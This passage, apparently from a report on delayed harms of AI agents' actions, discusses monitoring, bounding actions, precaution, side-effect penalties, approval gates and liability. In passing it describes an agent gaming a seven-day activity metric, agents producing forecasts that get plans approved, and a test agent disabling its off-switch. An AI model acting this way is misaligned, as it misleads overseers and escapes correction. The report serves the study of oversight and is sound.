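An index can also mislead when something unrecorded affects both the early measure and the late outcome. People with plenty of free time use an online service more and stay with it longer. A redesign that increases use doesn't give anyone more free time, so an index built from old records will overestimate its benefit. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that short-term use may even rise while long-term retention falls.

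Agents make such failures more likely because they can act on the measure directly. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a service where activity after seven days has predicted activity after sixty. If the service starts sending a notification every seven days, seven-day activity rises but no longer predicts sixty-day activity. An agent rewarded for seven-day activity could easily find this tactic.

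A surrogate index would fail for a simpler reason with the date library. The new version changes no failure rate, complaint count or bill between April and October, so any index built from those measures would predict no effect.

### What long experiments have found

Sigerson and colleagues report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms typically run experiments for between three days and three months, and most of the experts thought that effects rarely change direction later. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95 per cent of 200 experiments. At that rate, a platform that runs 10,000 experiments a year would still decide differently after two months than after two weeks in about 500 of them. Two months is also short compared with the delays in this report's examples.

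The known reversals mostly concern the quality of content. Facebook removed some quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time fell by 0.5 per cent in the first three weeks, but after three months it was higher than the comparison group's. The experts also said reversals are more common in pricing and aggressive charging in games. Early results are therefore least trustworthy for agents that write for the public or set prices.

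The evidence that reversals are rare has two weaknesses. Companies usually end an experiment early if it has a very large effect, so they have few long records of bad changes. They also mostly measure activity and revenue, so a user who sleeps badly because of an app but keeps using it counts as a success.

Some early estimates prove accurate. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a surrogate index using more than a month of data gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months, but the researchers had to wait the 18 months to confirm this. Sigerson and colleagues likewise conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. In a 21-month test of advertising on the music service Pandora, some effects after a year were more than double those at two months, and methods without random assignment sometimes got even the direction of an effect wrong.

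### Keeping some people untouched

The simplest long experiment is a permanent holdout, in which the operator keeps a small random share of users on the old version for years. This costs money and may deny those users an improvement. Operators also tend to keep changing the new version, so after two years the comparison measures the combined effect of many changes rather than the effect of the one they were worried about.

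A holdout of individuals doesn't work well when the people in it talk to everyone else, as in the referendum example. The operator can instead assign whole towns to the old or new version, so that most conversations stay within one group. But people in the same town resemble each other, so each extra person surveyed there adds less information. The operator has to multiply the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

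where m is the number of people surveyed per town and ρ is how alike they are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers to 1 for identical. The referendum trial needed about 40,000 people in each group. With 100 people per town and ρ = 0.01, it needs about 80,000, spread over 800 towns. Surveying more people in each town reduces the number of towns, but never below about 400 per group.

In a staggered introduction, everyone eventually gets the change, but in random order. Suppose the housing ministry divides 300 councils into six groups and gives one more group the new rule each year. Halfway through the third year, 150 councils have the rule and 150 don't, so researchers can compare how many families take in elderly relatives. If the ministry adds a group every month instead, all the councils have the rule within five months, and by the third year there are none without it to compare.

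| Action | Whom the operator can leave untouched | What weakens the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing information | Nobody, once the page is public | Anyone can read and copy it |
| Persuading people | Some users of an assistant, or whole towns | Persuaded people talk to others |
| Changing shared software | Machines the operator manages | Everyone else can download the release |
| Setting prices | Separate local markets | Rivals and customers cross between markets |
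| Changing institutions | Some councils or regions, if the law allows | Other bodies copy the rule |

None of these designs work when an action reaches everyone at once, because no unaffected group is left for comparison. Researchers can then only compare outcomes before and after the action, which Google calls risky. An operator cannot create a control group afterwards. The study of German petrol stations had one only because the stations happened to adopt pricing software at different times.

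### How drug regulators look for harm

Drug regulators often have to look for harm without a control group. They ask doctors, patients and manufacturers to report suspected side effects, and the World Health Organization pools reports from more than 100 countries in a database called VigiBase. The reports don't show how many people took a drug without trouble, so analysts can't calculate how often it causes harm. Instead they calculate how many reports would mention both the drug and the reaction if the two were unrelated:

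expected reports = (reports on the drug × reports of the reaction) / all reports

Suppose a database holds a million reports, of which 2,000 concern a painkiller and 10,000 concern heart attacks. About 20 should mention both by chance. If 60 do, the ratio of actual to expected reports is 3. Small counts vary a lot by chance, so analysts look at the lower end of the range in which the true ratio probably lies. In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (2018), Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues counted a signal when that lower end reached 2. A signal is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove that the drug caused the reaction.

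Reports of side effects work poorly when the side effect is a common illness. When a 70-year-old who takes a painkiller for arthritis has a heart attack, few doctors suspect the drug. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 90 per cent of serious drug reactions go unreported.

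Rofecoxib, the painkiller sold as Vioxx, came onto the market in 1999, and more than 80 million people took it. In June 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received the results of a trial in which 0.5 per cent of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent on an older painkiller, naproxen. The initial explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. The manufacturer withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after another trial in which patients on Vioxx had more heart attacks and strokes than patients on a placebo.

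Patadia and colleagues found that the signal in VigiBase crossed the threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal. Of the 2,422 reports of heart attacks in people taking Vioxx, 93 per cent described attacks that happened before the withdrawal but were reported only afterwards, because of the publicity.

Ordinary health records contained the evidence much earlier. Patadia and colleagues searched records covering 30 million people in four European countries and found a strong signal from the third quarter of 2000. Their method did not adjust for other differences between patients, such as how ill they already were. Moslemzadeh and colleagues dealt with much of that problem in British records by comparing each patient's use of Vioxx in the three months before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use in earlier periods. Two years of data were enough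 to show the risk. Even with another year to get the records, researchers would have had the result more than two years before the withdrawal.

Earlier evidence might not have reduced the harm. The FDA added a warning to the label in 2002, but FDA scientist David Graham told a Senate committee that the warning had "absolutely no effect" on how often doctors prescribed the high dose (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*, 2004). He cited an estimate of nearly 28,000 excess heart attacks and sudden deaths.

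### What exists for AI

The health records were useful because doctors had recorded who took the drug and who fell ill, whether or not anyone suspected a link. Few comparable records exist for AI agents. An operator may log an agent's actions, but usually nobody connects that log to what later happened to the people affected.

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on three workshops and 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories. Five cover whether a system works, stays available, serves its users well, resists attack and follows the rules. The sixth, "large-scale impacts", covers system properties that have wide downstream effects.

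That last category is the closest to the actions discussed here, and it is still undeveloped. Rao and colleagues found that there is no settled way to measure benefits to people and that open-weight models are hard to track after release. They also limited their review to AI systems and the components that interact with them directly, leaving out social indicators and economic trends. The housing rule's effect on elderly relatives would show up only in such data.

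AI incident databases resemble the drug-reporting system and have its weaknesses more severely. Each database uses its own criteria, companies have little incentive to report, and one workshop participant complained that which incidents get recorded depends heavily on news coverage. As with Vioxx, reports may therefore arrive mainly after the public has heard of a problem. Rao and colleagues also cite the worry that some harms fall on thousands of people and may be invisible in any single case. For example, a driver who was overcharged three cents for a litre of petrol would probably not report it.

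A closer equivalent to health records would link consequential agent actions to outcomes that others already record, such as refunds, outages and court claims. Each action would be listed with its date and the people or systems it reached. Investigators could then search for patterns before anyone complained. The linked records would also let companies and governments learn a great deal about individuals, so access would need strict limits.

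### Simulating the effects beforehand

Surveillance shortens the time between harm and its discovery, but somebody has to suffer the harm first. A simulation can sometimes reveal the harm before the agent acts. The volunteer could have run a test computer's clock through a whole year of billing in a few minutes, and the repeated hour in April would have caused the double charge in the test. This works because the test computer runs the same code as the real systems.

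Simulating a population is much harder because a model has to stand in for the people. Luke Hewitt and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-4's predictions for 70 American survey experiments had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, although the model tended to overestimate their size. Predicting particular people has been less accurate. In 2025 Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins", language models given detailed information about real individuals, and found across 19 studies that the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was only about 0.2. Also in 2025, the best model on SimBench, a test of how well models reproduce the spread of human answers, scored about 41 out of 100. Newer models may well do better.

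Better scores on such tests would still provide little evidence about slow effects, because the tests mostly cover what people answer or choose in a short study. Researchers have to wait three years to check a forecast of how a housing rule will affect families after three years. They can save time by testing a model on past policies, but its training data may include the results.

An agent's forecast for an action it proposes needs a separate check. An agent that overlooked the repeated hour when it wrote the code will probably leave it out of the simulation too. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks may also learn to produce forecasts that get its plans approved. A different model, or a person with different knowledge, should therefore choose some of the scenarios. Someone other than the agent should also record each forecast before the action and score it later.

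Scoring a forecast takes a long time when the predicted harm is rare. Suppose an agent forecasts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious fault in each release. Even if 1,000 releases have no such fault, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. If faults take six months to appear, the checker also has to wait six months after the last release.

### Evidence that comes too late to withdraw the action

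Suppose a programmer finds the date library's fault in August. The volunteer can't recall the copies inside other companies' products, but those companies have about two months to replace them before the clocks change. If an action's reach doubles every ten days, as in the earlier example, evidence that arrives 60 days sooner arrives when the action has reached one sixty-fourth as many people. The earlier evidence protects the remaining people only if somebody can stop the spread.

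Early evidence can also stop an agent from repeating the mistake. If the same agent maintains two hundred libraries, a fault in one is a reason to pause its releases and check the rest for the same fault. Other operators who use the same model can check their own code. CAST came too late for the patients who had already died, but it gave doctors a reason to stop prescribing the two drugs to similar patients.

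Even when nobody can stop the spread, as with published model weights, early evidence lets people protect themselves and begin repairs. The volunteer who learns of the fault in August has to find the companies that use the library, and every week of searching shortens the two months those companies have to fix it.

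## Deciding whether to act, shrink the action or wait

The volunteer's search in August would have taken an afternoon if only ten firms had received the new version of the date library. In April the agent could have published it as a pre-release, which Python's standard installer, for example, normally skips unless somebody asks for it. Suppose ten billing firms, each with 1,000 customers who pay €2 an hour, had agreed to try it and not pass it on. The repeated hour in October would then have overcharged those customers by €20,000 in total, which the firms could have refunded. An action is bounded when the operator can name the largest possible loss beforehand, which requires limits on how many people the action can reach, how much each can lose and how long the loss can go on.

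### Ways to bound an action

| Method | What it changes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller audience | Reach, if recipients can't pass the thing on | Most people wait for the benefit, and rare harms stay hidden |
| A cap on total reach across all agents | Reach | Operators have to share a count, and useful actions compete for places |
| A cancellation period | Reversibility, until the period ends | Urgent actions take effect late |
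| Authority that expires | Reach, by stopping further actions | Somebody has to review and renew it |
| A rule that expires | Reversibility | People can't plan on the rule staying |
| A regional pilot | Reach, and the chance of recognising harm | Some regions carry the risk while others wait |
| A proposal to an existing body | Reach, until the body adopts it | Reviewers' time |

None of these makes a harm appear sooner. A pilot makes it easier to recognise, because it preserves a control group.

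Limiting each agent separately is not enough when there are many. If an operator runs fifty agents and lets each contact 1,000 people, together they can reach 50,000. A shared counter with a total limit solves this if every agent reserves its contacts before acting. If the agents only read the counter, two of them can see that one contact is left and both use it. The counter also misses agents that other companies run, so a cap works best at a point that all agents have to pass through, such as a package registry or a messaging service.

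A cancellation period delays when an action becomes final. European Union law, for example, gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases. An operator could similarly hold an agent's public posts for a day before they appear. As with embargoes and release waiting periods, the hold helps only if someone checks for faults during that time.

An agent's authority can also have a time limit. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal body for AI agents, similar to a company, in which one agent can grant another narrow permissions that expire after any chosen period. Permission to publish might last thirty days, after which a person has to renew it. This limits how many faulty releases the agent can make, but it doesn't recall those already made.

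Expiry helps more when it applies to a rule. If parliament had set the new definition of a household to expire after four years, the old definition would have returned unless parliament voted to keep the new one. By then researchers would have noticed that fewer families were taking in elderly relatives. Expiry after one year would have helped much less, because parliament would have had only a year of correct payments to judge by. Renewal can also become a habit. The US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, extended them briefly, and then made 14 of them permanent. Even if the housing rule lapsed, councils would still have to replace the software they had bought for it.

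A regional pilot would have spared most families, but those in the pilot regions would have carried all the risk. Some of the harm could not have been undone, such as a grandparent spending two years in a care home because of the rule.

An agent can also propose a change to a body that already has a procedure for reviewing it, such as by sending a suggested edit to a library's maintainers or a draft to a standards committee. Until the body adopts the proposal, it affects few people besides those who read it, and afterwards somebody has the authority to amend it. However, reviewers' time is already scarce on projects such as DataFusion, and adoption doesn't prove that a proposal is safe, as with the housing rule, which Parliament approved by its normal procedure.

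### What waiting is worth

An operator who can't limit an action's effects can postpone it. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analysed the choice between developing a natural area and waiting, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. A government that preserves a valley can still build on it later, but it can't get the valley back once it has built. If the government will learn more about what the valley is worth, it has a reason to preserve it for now, even when building looks slightly better on present evidence.

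The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and there is some opportunity to learn more.

Suppose an action has a 97 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 3 per cent chance of losing 200, and nobody can undo it. Money or benefits a year from now count for 5 per cent less than today's. The operator has three choices:

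- Act now: 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 200 = 3.7
- Wait a year, learn the truth and act only if the action is safe: (0.97 × 10) / 1.05 ≈ 9.2
- Wait a year, learn nothing and act anyway: 3.7 / 1.05 ≈ 3.5

Waiting is worth 5.7 more with the information than without it, and that difference is the quasi-option value. Without the information, waiting is slightly worse than acting at once.

Even a poor test justifies a year's delay here, because the delay alone reduces the action's value by only about 5 per cent. If a year of testing would catch a bad action with probability q and never reject a good one, waiting is worth (3.7 + 6q) / 1.05. This exceeds 3.7, the value of acting now, once q is above about 3 per cent.

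Waiting often reduces the gain by more than this. A security fix, for example, loses much of its value if it is delayed while attackers are using the hole it closes. If a year's delay cut the gain from 10 to 4, waiting would be no better than acting now, even if it gave the operator perfect information. Waiting also adds little when the operator can repair most of the damage. If a rollback would limit the loss to 20, acting now would be worth 9.1.

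Waiting therefore helps only if evidence can come from somewhere other than the act itself. If the new version of the date library had sat on the volunteer's computer for a year, nobody would have learned anything about it unless somebody had read the code, run it with the clock set to October or tried it at a few firms. An operator who decides to wait should be able to say what evidence they expect, from whom and by when. Otherwise they may face the same decision a year later with the same information.

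Sometimes a small trial is the only source of evidence. If the operator can limit the action to 1 per cent of its audience for a year, and the trial reveals the truth, the trial and the later release to everyone else are together worth about 9.18, only slightly less than the 9.24 from waiting and learning the truth without a trial. The trial fails if the harm takes longer than a year to appear, or is too rare to be seen among so few people.

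### When nobody can name the largest loss

The calculation above needs a figure for the worst outcome, and for many actions with global reach nobody has a credible one. An agent can still calculate expected value using a guess. The great advantage of expected value is that it counts the harm of acting and the harm of not acting equally, so deaths that publishing the lorcainide results might have prevented count as much as deaths that a dangerous publication causes.

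But the answer may depend entirely on the guess. If the loss in the example is 400 instead of 200, the value of acting falls from 3.7 to −2.3. An additional one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000 would lower it by another 10. Even a thousand trouble-free releases would be only weak evidence about whether that chance is one in a thousand or one in a million.

Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes two limited forms of precaution. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When a catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case. The first principle is attractive because it lets regulators spend money on an option instead of imposing a ban. A housing ministry that keeps its old software, and a few staff who can run it, is paying for such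 an option.

It is hard to know how much to give up for the chance to wait. In the example, being able to wait and learn the truth is worth up to 5.5 more than acting now, but calculating that figure requires probabilities that Sunstein's regulators don't have. Inaction can be irreversible too, as the lorcainide case showed. Sunstein argued in an earlier book, *Laws of Fear* (2005), that stronger versions of the precautionary principle rule out nearly every option, including doing nothing, because nearly every option carries some risk.

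Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend a much stricter rule for what they call ruin, a loss from which a whole system can't recover. Their first main argument is that small risks add up, as they do over the steps of a long task, so ruin becomes almost certain if people take even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of it often enough. Their second is that a harm that lasts forever is infinite, so even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite benefit.

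They conclude that whoever proposes such an action should have to show with near-certainty that it is safe, or redesign it so that it can't cause ruin. They apply this rule only to harm that is both system-wide and irreversible. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough for a small amount of nuclear power, because an accident would stay local, but that the rule should cover genetically modified crops, because these spread and interbreed with wild plants.

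The argument about repetition matters for agents, which may take the same small gamble thousands of times a day. But ruin becomes certain only if the risk per action doesn't fall fast enough. If the first action carries a one-in-ten-thousand risk of ruin and each later action carries half the risk of the one before it, the total risk stays below two in ten thousand however many actions the agent takes.

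The argument about infinite harm has a worse problem. If withholding a vaccine design leaves a minute chance of a pandemic that ends civilisation, then publishing and withholding both have infinite expected harm, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either. The argument also applies to few of the actions described so far. The date library and the German petrol prices fall far short of ruin, though publishing the sequence of a sufficiently deadly virus might not.

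A fixed prohibition doesn't require estimating probabilities. An operator might forbid its agents ever to publish instructions for making a pathogen, whatever the expected benefit. Such a rule is easy to apply. It is also hard to argue around, which is valuable because language models are persuasive, and an agent trying to finish a task may produce a plausible case for almost anything.

The objection to prohibitions is that someone has to write them before knowing all the cases. A ban on releasing software without a month's notice would prevent some careless releases, but it would also have delayed the first fix for Log4Shell while attackers were breaking into companies. Prohibitions work best for actions that are rarely worthwhile, because wrongly refusing them does little harm. For an ordinary release or a change to a benefit rule, it seems better to limit the possible loss first and then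 compare expected values.

### When the most optimistic actor decides

These rules do little good if one person follows them and somebody else with the same virus sequence publishes it anyway. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this can happen even when everyone means well. For example, many people could have imported European rabbits to Australia. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, expecting them to do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

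Suppose an action is harmful, with a true value of −1. Each of N actors estimates its value independently and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor goes wrong if their error exceeds +1, which has a probability p of 15.9 per cent. The action happens unless all N actors decline, so its probability is

1 − (1 − p)^N

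| Actors who could act alone | Chance that somebody takes the harmful action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The highest estimate determines whether anyone acts, and the more people make an estimate, the further above the truth the highest one tends to be. This happens even though nobody in this example is selfish or biased towards acting.

If five actors vote and respect the majority, the harmful action goes ahead about 3 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent if each can act alone. If any of the five can veto the action, they make the opposite mistake, blocking it 58 per cent of the time when its true value is +1.

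This model also applies to many copies of one agent, but the copies share many errors because they run on the same AI model. They still differ in their instructions, in what they have read and in the random element of their answers. Suppose 1,000 copies consider the harmful action, and shared causes account for 64 per cent of the variance in their errors. If any copy may act alone, at least one does so about 87 per cent of the time. Requiring a majority vote lowers the chance of the action to about 11 per cent. Adding more copies would hardly lower it further, because the shared error pushes all the votes the same way.

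This is a strong argument for making such decisions collectively, and for including members who aren't copies, such as a person or a model from another developer. Bostrom and colleagues likewise expect voting to reduce bias only if the voters' biases are at least partly independent. The calculation also applies to a single agent that reconsiders a rejected action every morning, because one misjudgment is enough for it to act. An operator should therefore record refusals and require new evidence before any copy reopens the question.

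Actors who can't communicate can set a higher threshold for acting on their own estimates. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two actors should act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. To set the threshold, an actor must know roughly how many others could act, which the operator of one agent may not know. The actors can also let one of them decide, or defer to existing law or custom. If no suitable body exists, they can create a procedure. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where attendees agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

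The main objection is that conformity would have prevented a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most of the people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this objection and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour their principle. They reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones. They also suggest that a vote could include the people the action would affect, and many outsiders might have supported Ellsberg.

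The objection is weaker for agents than for people. A human whistleblower usually acts once and risks prison or losing their career, which discourages careless leaks. An operator can run thousands of copies of an agent, and none of them face that risk. An agent can also report a concern to a person without publishing anything, though that doesn't help if the only people it can report to are the ones hiding the harm.

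### Training agents to avoid side effects

Holding a vote on every action would be slow, so some researchers have tried to make caution part of an agent's goal. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, they subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent disrupts its surroundings.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, base the penalty on what the agent can still bring about. They compare the current state of the world with a baseline, the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing at the last step. For every possible state s, they calculate its reachability R, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the agent can get there in fewer steps. The penalty is

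d = average over all s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

and the agent tries to maximise its ordinary reward minus β × d, where β sets how cautious it is. In one test, the agent has to move a box to reach its goal. Pushing the box into a corner makes many states unreachable, so it costs more than pushing the box sideways. A simpler measure, which only asked whether the agent could return to the baseline, gave the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

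Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals instead of states, in a method called attainable utility preservation. They give the agent a set of extra goals and calculate how well it could achieve each one after an action a, compared with doing nothing:

penalty = sum over all goals i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

Here Q_i is the maximum future reward the agent could collect by pursuing goal i. An increase in Q_i counts as much as a decrease, partly so that the agent gains nothing by avoiding its own shutdown. The extra goals need not be related to the harm. In one small grid world, five randomly generated goals were enough to make the agent avoid a side effect that none of them described.

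Both methods miss delayed harm if the agent compares only the immediate results. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. The agent gets no penalty just after the action because the vase is still intact. It also gets none when the vase falls off the end and breaks, because by then the vase would break even if the agent did nothing.

Turner and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. It can do nothing at the first step and still disable the switch at the second, so the immediate comparison shows almost no difference and gives a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch. A comparison with actual shutdown would give 250, at the discount rate used in their experiments. In the corresponding test, the version of the agent that didn't plan ahead disabled the switch.

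The remedy is to simulate what would happen with and without the action. Turner and colleagues' planning agents simulated events up to the ninth step. Krakovna and colleagues extended the comparison to all later steps, but gave more distant steps less weight. At a discount of 1 per cent a day, a permanent harm that begins after 180 days would count for 16 per cent as much as one that begins immediately. Both groups used perfect models of very small worlds. Krakovna and colleagues say that their exact method, which checks the route between every pair of states, isn't practical for anything more complex.

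The agent that edited the date library had no such model of the billing industry. If it had foreseen the double charges, it could have corrected the code. Side-effect penalties are useful against harms that an agent can predict but has no reason to avoid, and the agent did not predict this one. A penalty might still have discouraged the release, because publication immediately rules out any future in which nobody has a copy, but it would have discouraged a flawless release just as much.

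Researchers have since tried related penalties on language-model agents. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the penalty's strength based on the losses seen so far, so six months without visible harm would make their agent less cautious.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that do favours for one team, some of which could harm an absent team. With a penalty for such harm, the share of these potentially harmful favours that did damage fell from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. Automatic reports of what an edit had broken seemed to help agents keep granting favours in safer ways. These reports work because the damage shows up in the next round of tests.

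Learning from damage that shows up weeks later is harder, partly because the agent's own earlier choices affect what it observes in the meantime. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) addresses this problem for agents that run businesses. Its working hypothesis is that agents learn best from records that connect each decision to the situation at the time and its later consequences. Such records could improve predictions about decisions that businesses make often, but the first action of its kind would have none.

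### Rules for actions that leave the system

Developers mostly rely on approval before an agent does something that affects outsiders. OpenAI trained Operator, a web-browsing agent it launched in January 2025, to ask the user before significant steps such as placing an order or sending an email. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, now relies by default on the automatic classifier described earlier.

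Toolmakers can help by describing what their tools do. The Model Context Protocol lets them attach hints saying whether a tool only reads, whether it may destroy something and whether it deals with the outside world. The protocol's specification warns against trusting these hints unless they come from a trusted source. The hints also don't cover how to undo an action, who could undo it or for how long.

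Waghmare and Sufi compared the hints with their own draft labels for 481 tools. A gate that relied on the hints would have let through 20 tools that would go to a person under the labels, and stopped 41 that would not.

Their own gate has some of the most explicit rules for outward actions. By default it requires approval whenever recovery would take more than restoring a saved state, and it treats any unrecognised tool as irreversible. An operator can lower a tool's rating for a documented reason, but not while the tool delivers content to outsiders. Once an agent has read any data in a session, every later call that could send data out also counts as irreversible, unless all its destinations are on an approved list.

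Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs to see when the gate would have stopped for approval. It would have stopped at all 29 actions they could link to successful attacks, while a simpler rule that separates reading from writing would have stopped at 18. The whole improvement came from treating web visits as a possible way to leak data. In 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have stopped 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run, almost the same as the simpler rule. The replay couldn't show whether a person would have refused the harmful requests.

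These rules cover whether information leaves the system and largely ignore how far it spreads afterwards. An email to one customer and a post to a million readers get the same rating. A settings change that also notifies people is rated by how easily the agent can reverse the setting, even if those people have already acted on the notice. The gate also doesn't take into account how many other copies of the agent have made the same request, or when a fault could first appear.

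An operator could add the missing facts to each approval request: the most people the action could reach, the earliest and latest dates on which a fault might appear, and what harm a delay would do. For the date library, the request would have listed no limit on the number of people and no urgent need for the new version. Somebody would have had to go through the calendar to fill in the dates, and might well have stopped at the last Sunday of October.

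## Repair, compensation and liability after the harm

Suppose nobody checked the calendar in April, and the double charges go out on the last Sunday of October. Complaints reach the billing firms that evening. The staff who answer them have probably never heard of the date library or the agent that edited it. How much they can fix depends largely on what other people kept or practised months earlier.

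| Task | What somebody must have prepared |
|---|---|
| Find the action that caused the harm | Logs, and an old version for comparison |
| Find who is responsible | Records of who ran, instructed and approved the agent |
| Stop it happening again | A way to pause every copy of the agent |
| Reach the people affected | A list of recipients, or of the products that contain the library |
| Repair the damage or pay for it | Billing records, and somebody with money |
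| Keep essential services going meanwhile | A fallback that staff have practised |

### Tracing the harm to an action

A useful log of an agent's action includes the model and version, the instructions, what the agent had read, exactly what it sent or changed, and who approved it. For a software release, it also includes a digital fingerprint so that an engineer can match the copy inside a product to that release.

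These records are rarely all in one place. They may be split between the user's device, the user's account and systems that the AI provider controls, according to HaystackID, a company that handles evidence for lawsuits. Each holder may delete its part on its own schedule. The European Union's AI Act requires the automatic logs of "high-risk" systems to be kept for at least six months, but an agent that edits a date library would probably not count as high-risk. Even if it did, the six months for a release in the last week of April would end within days of the double charges.

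It seems sensible to keep logs for as long as evidence could plausibly take to appear, plus the time an investigation takes. For the library, that means at least a year and a half. To protect privacy, an operator can delete the text of old messages but keep their fingerprints, so that anyone who still has a message can show that the agent sent it.

Even a complete log shows only what the agent did. To find out whether the release caused the double charges, an engineer can run the billing program through the repeated hour with the March version of the library and then with the April version. If only the April version charges twice, the release caused the error. Researchers can't rerun three years of family life under the old housing rule, so they would need to compare the affected families with families in councils that had kept it.

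A comparison of that kind shows how many people an action harmed, but often not which ones. Suppose an agent's letters raise evictions among 100,000 tenant households from 5 to 6 per cent. Of the 6,000 evicted households, 1,000 would otherwise have kept their homes, so the chance that the letters caused any given eviction is one in six. Civil courts usually require claimants to show that the defendant more likely than not caused their loss, and on this evidence all 6,000 would lose. A claimant who has only such statistics must show that the action more than doubled the risk. The heart drugs in CAST would meet that standard, because patients on them died about 2.5 times as often as those on placebo, which means that each death had about a 60 per cent chance of being caused by the drugs.

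Settlements can compensate people without requiring each of them to prove what caused their injury. In 2007 the maker of the drug Vioxx agreed, without admitting fault, to pay $4.85 billion to people who had sued it. Claimants had to show that they had suffered a heart attack or stroke, had received at least 30 pills, and had taken some within the 14 days before. They did not have to prove that the drug was the cause, so some people whom it had not harmed also qualified.

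### Stopping the agent and reaching people

That same afternoon, the volunteer can revoke the agent's permission to publish. Other operators whose agents run on the same model can look for the same mistake only if somebody tells them about it, so a fast public notice matters more than a complete explanation.

Finding everyone who received the library is harder. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product, and a firm that has one for every product can search for the library in minutes. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to draw up such lists from December 2027. But the legal minimum covers only components the manufacturer included directly, and the date library mostly arrives inside other packages.

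Once a billing firm knows what happened, it can look for customers charged twice for the same hour and refund them without waiting for complaints, but it can't see which of them went overdrawn and missed a rent payment because of the extra charge. Those customers have to come forward, and the firm has to decide what evidence to accept.

### When nobody knows whose product it was

From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors prescribed a synthetic hormone called DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer that took at least ten years to develop in the women's daughters. About 200 companies had made DES, much of it to the same formula, and most daughters could no longer find out which company had made the pills their mothers took.

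Women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken while pregnant, often could not tell which company had made the pills. Under the ordinary rule they would have lost, because a claimant has to show which defendant harmed her. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court decided by four votes to three that one of these daughters could sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES on the market. Each company would have to pay a share of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took.

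Suppose the damages are $1 million, and the claimant has sued three companies with market shares of 50, 25 and 15 per cent. They owe $500,000, $250,000 and $150,000. The claimant receives only $900,000, because the same court confirmed in 1988 that none of the companies has to cover the missing 10 per cent. At least two of them are paying for an injury they did not cause, but over many cases each company pays for about as much harm as its pills caused.

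The method could help if agents from several AI companies had all written the same fault into different firms' software and nobody had recorded which agent wrote which copy. But it works best for identical products, and American courts have mostly refused to extend it to products that differ in how dangerous they are. Two agents built on the same model may have very different instructions and tools. The method also resolves only the question of whose product it was. A daughter still had to prove that DES had caused her illness, which was comparatively easy because young women hardly ever got that cancer otherwise. The evicted tenants have no injury so closely tied to one cause.

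### Late claims, missing money and small losses

Most legal systems set a deadline for claims. When harm is slow to appear, a deadline that runs from the date of sale can pass before anyone falls ill. New York had to pass a law in 1986 to reopen expired claims over the drug DES for a year.

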